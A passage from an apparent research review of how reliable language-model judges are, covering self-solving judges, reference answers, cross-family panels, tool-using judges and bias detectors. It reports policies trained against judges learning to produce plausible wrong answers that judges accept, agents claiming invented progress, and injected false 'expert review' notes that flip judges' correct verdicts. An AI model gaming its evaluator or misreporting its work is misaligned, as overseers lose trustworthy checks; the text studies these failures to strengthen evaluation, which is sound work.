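If the judge can solve only 60% of the problems that a strong policy answers correctly, it will reject 40% of that policy's correct answers. Zhou's experiment avoided this because the policy had to answer without reasoning, while the judge could use the full ability of the same model. A policy that also reasons in full would make fewer mistakes, but the judge would probably share a larger proportion of them. Zhou acknowledges that strongly correlated errors would weaken the result.

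A judge that solved each question without seeing the response also worked when its verdicts were used as the training reward. Over three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, whereas the ordinary judge's false acceptance rate on the same questions rose from 65% to 89%. This removed the policy's incentive to write convincing mistakes, but its maths accuracy stayed roughly flat over two rounds of training, as it did with the ordinary judge.

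Programming was harder, partly because correct programs can look different, so the judge can't just compare final answers. For each of 120 problems, Zhou had judges choose among 16 programs and measured how much the judges' approval of the chosen programs exceeded the share that passed hidden tests. When Qwen3-8B first sketched its own solution, this excess fell from 38 to 23 percentage points. With Qwen3-1.7B it rose from 59 to 64 points, presumably because most of that model's own solutions were wrong. Requiring a complete runnable program instead of a sketch gave nearly the same results. The 14-billion-parameter judge did no better than the 8-billion one when both sketched a solution first.

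These judges are all open models with at most 14 billion parameters, and none was released in 2026. It isn't known how much committing to its own answer first would help a current frontier judge. Such a judge would solve more of the problems, but it might also make fewer of these mistakes even without this step.

### When the judge can't answer the question

A judge that solves the problem first risks being misled by its own mistakes instead of the response's. GPT-4o, for example, rejected a correct answer of 1/3 because it had worked out 1/5. How much this matters depends on how closely a model's ability to judge answers follows its ability to solve problems.

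An early estimate comes from October 2024. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times and kept the questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. From these they made 350 pairs of responses, one correct and one wrong, for judges to choose between. They also had four of the judges answer the questions themselves:

| Model | Questions solved | Pairs judged correctly |
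|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 57.7% | 56.9% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% |

The overall figures are close, but the results differ widely between subjects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the coding problems but picked the correct program in only 64% of the pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 38% of the maths problems and picked the correct solution in 64% of the pairs. The solving and judging scores also aren't quite on the same scale, because each judge saw every pair in both orders and got no credit if its choice changed with the order. A judge that flipped a coin each time would therefore score 25%, not 50%.

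The judges in the table followed a prompt that asked them to write their own answer before analysing the two responses. GPT-4o scored 56.6% with this prompt and 50.9% with a plain prompt that asked for no explanation. The gain was largest in maths, at 9 points, but the coding score fell slightly. Some of the gain may come from writing any reasoning at all. With the own-answer prompt, o3-mini's score rose from 70.6% at low reasoning effort to 80.9% at high effort.

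Averages like these don't show whether a judge fails on the questions it can't answer. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked this question by question in *No Free Labels*. They collected expert verdicts on 1,200 responses to finance, maths and reasoning questions, and measured judges' agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In one test, GPT-4o chose between a correct and an incorrect response, using its own unchecked answer as the reference. Its kappa was 0.86 on the questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others.

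An answer that the judge has worked out for itself is therefore a good check only when it is right, and the judge usually can't tell. A reference from an expert avoids this. Krumdick and colleagues compared several references on the questions that GPT-4o could answer:

| Reference given to the judges | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and confirmed as correct | 0.61 |
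| None | 0.46 |
| Edited by a person to be wrong | 0.21 |

Judges did much worse with a wrong reference answer than with none. A wrong reference differs from every correct response but matches a wrong one only if both contain the same error, so most of the added mistakes were probably rejections of correct responses. With an expert's reference, the small Qwen2.5-7B could judge better than GPT-4o could without one.

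Writing, cleaning and checking each finance question and its reference answer took about an hour. Having a model write the reference answers is faster but risks errors. When Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark, they found 15 with a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

Newer models also defer to bad references. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models mark answers to 1,151 school and university physics questions. Giving the models official solutions made their marks more accurate, while giving them false solutions made their marks less accurate. Even with the false solutions, the models ranked the answers in much the same order as the human markers did, so they seem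 to have used some of their own knowledge of physics rather than relying on the false solutions alone.

Even a correct reference only exposes errors that it contradicts. In a control experiment in *JuryProbe* (2026), a panel of judges checked 300 claims that contained an added error on a point the reference didn't cover. The panel accepted 42 of them (14%), and it accepted all 300 sound claims. This is a problem for judging long responses, where a reference may confirm the final answer but not cover most of the derivation.

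### Asking a different model

A judge that shares the solver's misconception will repeat the mistake however carefully it works, so the natural response is to use a different model as the judge. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* with 37 open models on nine sets of problems, from Sudoku to university science. The models reasoned before each verdict and judged their own solutions, those of other models in the same family, and those of models in other families.

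Judges that were stronger solvers accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own model family, but slightly fewer from other families. Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' solutions were in wording and content. Judges accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions were more similar to their own, even when the two models came from different families.

To compare these arrangements, Lu and colleagues ask what a developer would gain by sampling answers until the judge accepts one:

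gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

In the earlier example, where a policy was right 25% of the time but 62.5% of its accepted answers were correct, the gain would be 37.5 points. In practice, the gain was smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged models from other families. It was larger for maths and logic puzzles than for questions of fact, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

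Training models to reason widened the difference. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after this training. The trained models solved more problems and judged solutions from other model families better, but they accepted more of their own wrong answers. One possible reason is that such models already check their work as they go, so the mistakes that remain are the ones they are worst at detecting. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those by the DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

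The strength of the solver may account for part of the pattern. When a strong model judges its own answers, every wrong answer comes from a strong solver, and Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that almost any judge has more trouble catching such errors. When it judges answers from other model families, many of the wrong ones come from weak solvers. Lu and colleagues average over these solvers, so their comparison between families doesn't separate the effect of similarity from the effect of solver strength. It also can't show whether judges favor familiar arguments or hold the same false beliefs as the solvers.

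Using a different model as the judge may also help less once a policy has trained against a judge. In Zhou's experiment, the policy trained only on Qwen3-4B's verdicts, but judges from other families also accepted more of its wrong answers after training. The share accepted rose from 48% to 57% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 76% to 92% for Gemma-3-12B. A panel that required all three judges to accept an answer still accepted 55% of the wrong ones.

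When Zhou used that panel as the training reward, the policy learned to satisfy all three judges at once. The panel's false acceptance rate rose from 41% to 73%. The rate for Qwen3-14B, which was not used in training, rose from 56% to 85%. A panel is useful if its members make different mistakes, but these judges all scored how plausible the response looked, so an answer that became more plausible to one became more plausible to the others.

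### Checking with tools

A judge with tools can open a database, inspect files or run a program, so its findings depend on what it checks rather than on anyone's account of it. Such evidence should be harder to argue away. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested whether these judges stand by their findings.

Brown and colleagues tested four judges: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. The judges evaluated AI agents' work on five sets of tasks, using the full record of each attempt. Brown and colleagues first recorded each judge's verdict over three runs. They then repeated the test with a false note in the prompt saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict.

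In one task, an agent had moved 200 rows of data to a new database. The judge queried the database, confirmed that all 200 rows were there, and passed the work. When given the note, it again confirmed all 200 rows but failed the work, deferring to the expert.

Adding the note reversed up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the tasks. Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models, one of which was Opus 4.7 itself, compare the runs with and without the note. The panel classed 67% of Sonnet's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus's as "over-trust", in which the judge investigates as before, reaches the right conclusion, and then sides with the note. The two open judges more often stopped investigating early or invented evidence. These labels rest on the judges' transcripts, which are uncertain evidence of why the judges changed their verdicts. The note's overall effect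 is much more certain, because nothing else in the task changed.

The two Claude judges reversed their verdicts more often in runs where they took more steps. Harder tasks probably need more steps and leave more room for doubt, so this doesn't show that investigating made the judges more suggestible. All the judges had tools, so the experiment can't show whether judges with tools are easier or harder to sway than judges that only read.

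The 40% isn't an estimate of how often a flawed argument would persuade a judge with tools. Unlike a derivation, a note of this kind gives no argument, claims an expert's authority, and comes with the judge's instructions, where a judge has some reason to trust it. When Brown and colleagues moved the note into the agent's record, where a response's own claims would appear, it had about half the effect. On four of the five sets of tasks, notes claiming failure also overturned more correct verdicts than notes claiming success, so the main harm was rejecting good work.

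Programming tasks from the benchmark SWE-Bench-Verified, which have executable tests, produced fewer reversals than tasks that involved inspecting files. Brown and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how directly a judge can verify the result, though they didn't measure this. The explanation is plausible because a failed test leaves a judge less room for reinterpretation than a directory listing, which can be read to support almost any conclusion. A test's result also doesn't depend on how well the program's author argued. In the earlier example, a Python script called a screenshot function that the library doesn't seem to have. If the function is missing, the script would fail however much the response praised it.

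Tests check only the behaviour that someone thought to test, and a judge that chooses its own tests can choose easy ones. SWE-Bench-Verified was also the only set of tasks where false notes of success did more harm than false notes of failure. Brown and colleagues suspect that the notes were more believable because the agent had already passed tests.

The most effective remedy tested was a one-sentence warning to the judge not to defer to earlier reviews, which cut Sonnet's harmful reversals from 18% to 5%. But the notes had also corrected 30% of the verdicts that Sonnet got wrong without them, and the warning cut that to 12%. Making the judge cite evidence for each requirement reduced harmful reversals only to 16%, perhaps because a lack of evidence wasn't the main problem.

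### Having a second model review the verdict

Another option is to check the judge's verdicts without changing the judge. In *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (NeurIPS 2025), Yang, Bao and colleagues built a separate model called a Reasoning-based Bias Detector. It reads the question, the candidate responses and the judge's verdict, then writes an analysis and flags the verdict if it looks biased. If the verdict is flagged, the judge receives the analysis and decides again. This repeats until the detector no longer flags the verdict or the process reaches a limit.

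Yang and colleagues trained the detector on 1,670 analyses in which a larger reasoning model had correctly identified whether a verdict was biased. The analyses covered four biases: a preference for longer responses, sensitivity to the order of the responses, deference to a claimed majority, and a preference for a cheerful tone.

The test of length comes close to the subject of flawed arguments. Each pair came from GSM8K and set a correct final answer with no working, typically two tokens long, against a wrong answer with a derivation of about 139 tokens. These are the shares of pairs in which judges chose the correct answer, before and after review by the 8-billion-parameter detector:

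| Judge | Alone | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.0% | 96.4% |
| GPT-4o | 71.6% | 91.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.2% | 94.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22.6% | 87.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.2% | 92.0% |

When Llama-3.1-8B judged alone, it chose the wrong answer that came with a derivation about four times out of five. A 2-billion-parameter model had written the derivations, so they weren't especially good.

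A detector could do well on this test by learning that the short answer is always right. Yang and colleagues checked for this with pairs in which the longer answer was always correct. A version that had learned only to label verdicts as biased or unbiased failed completely, while the version that wrote an analysis still performed well. The detector may still succeed partly by solving the problems itself, because it started from a reasoning model that should find grade-school maths easy. If so, it acts as a second, independent solver and would help less on problems it can't solve.

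Across eight judges and all four biases, accuracy rose by an average of 18.5 points, mostly because of gains on the length test. When the prompt included a false claim that 90% of people preferred the worse response, GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from 51.8% to 58.8% after review. The method also requires at least one call to a second model for every verdict, and more whenever the detector flags a problem.

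Asking a model to reconsider can also make it abandon a correct answer. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B checking its own answers, which differs from judging another model's. On everyday multiple-choice questions, checking every answer lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3%. On MATH-500, the model replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 1.0% of problems, down from 2.2%, when it checked only the answers that seemed likely to need repair. But doubling the token limit for the first attempt was about as accurate and used 28% fewer tokens. If the same holds for judges, developers should give a judge enough tokens to solve the problem before adding a second check.

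### Effects and costs

The table also includes three measures from the earlier experiments: leaving the question out of the prompt, training judges on truncated solutions, and letting a judge think longer about an agent's record. The effects come from different tasks and judges, so their sizes aren't comparable between rows.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Measured effect | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
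| Judge commits to its own answer and accepts only a match | Following the derivation | Qwen3-4B accepted 1.2% of wrong maths answers, against 72% when only told to solve the problem | Full solution to every problem; rejects correct answers when the judge is wrong; made a 1.7B judge worse on code |
| Judge solves the problem without seeing the response | Following the derivation | 1% of wrong answers accepted, 3% of correct ones rejected | As above; needs answers that can be matched |
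| Reference answer from an expert | Judge doesn't know the answer | Agreement with experts of 0.69, against 0.46 with no reference | About an hour per question; a wrong reference lowered agreement to 0.21 |
| Judge from another model family | Sharing the solver's misconception | Larger gains than when models judged themselves | A panel of three families still accepted 55% of wrong answers from a trained policy |
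| Tools and executable tests | Claims that the text alone can't settle | Fewer reversals on tasks with executable tests; no comparison with judges that lacked tools | A working environment and good tests; false notes still overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts |
| Warning not to defer to earlier reviews | Deference to a stated verdict | Harmful reversals fell from 18% to 5% | Helpful corrections fell from 30% to 12% |
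| Second model reviews the verdict | Preference for a long derivation over a bare answer | GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 71.6% to 91.2% | Extra model calls for every verdict; much smaller gains on other biases |
| Question left out of the prompt, as tested by Zhao and colleagues | Accepting empty responses | Qwen2.5-72B's false acceptances on GSM8K fell from 87.6% to 0% | Needs a reference; risky where wording varies |
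| Training on truncated solutions, also by Zhao and colleagues | Accepting empty responses | Average false acceptances fell from 1.1% to 0.1% | 20,000 extra training examples; not tested against a policy in training |
| More thinking about an agent's record | Believing invented progress | The rise in Claude Sonnet 4's false acceptances shrank from 36% to 22%, in relative terms | Up to eight times as many thinking tokens |
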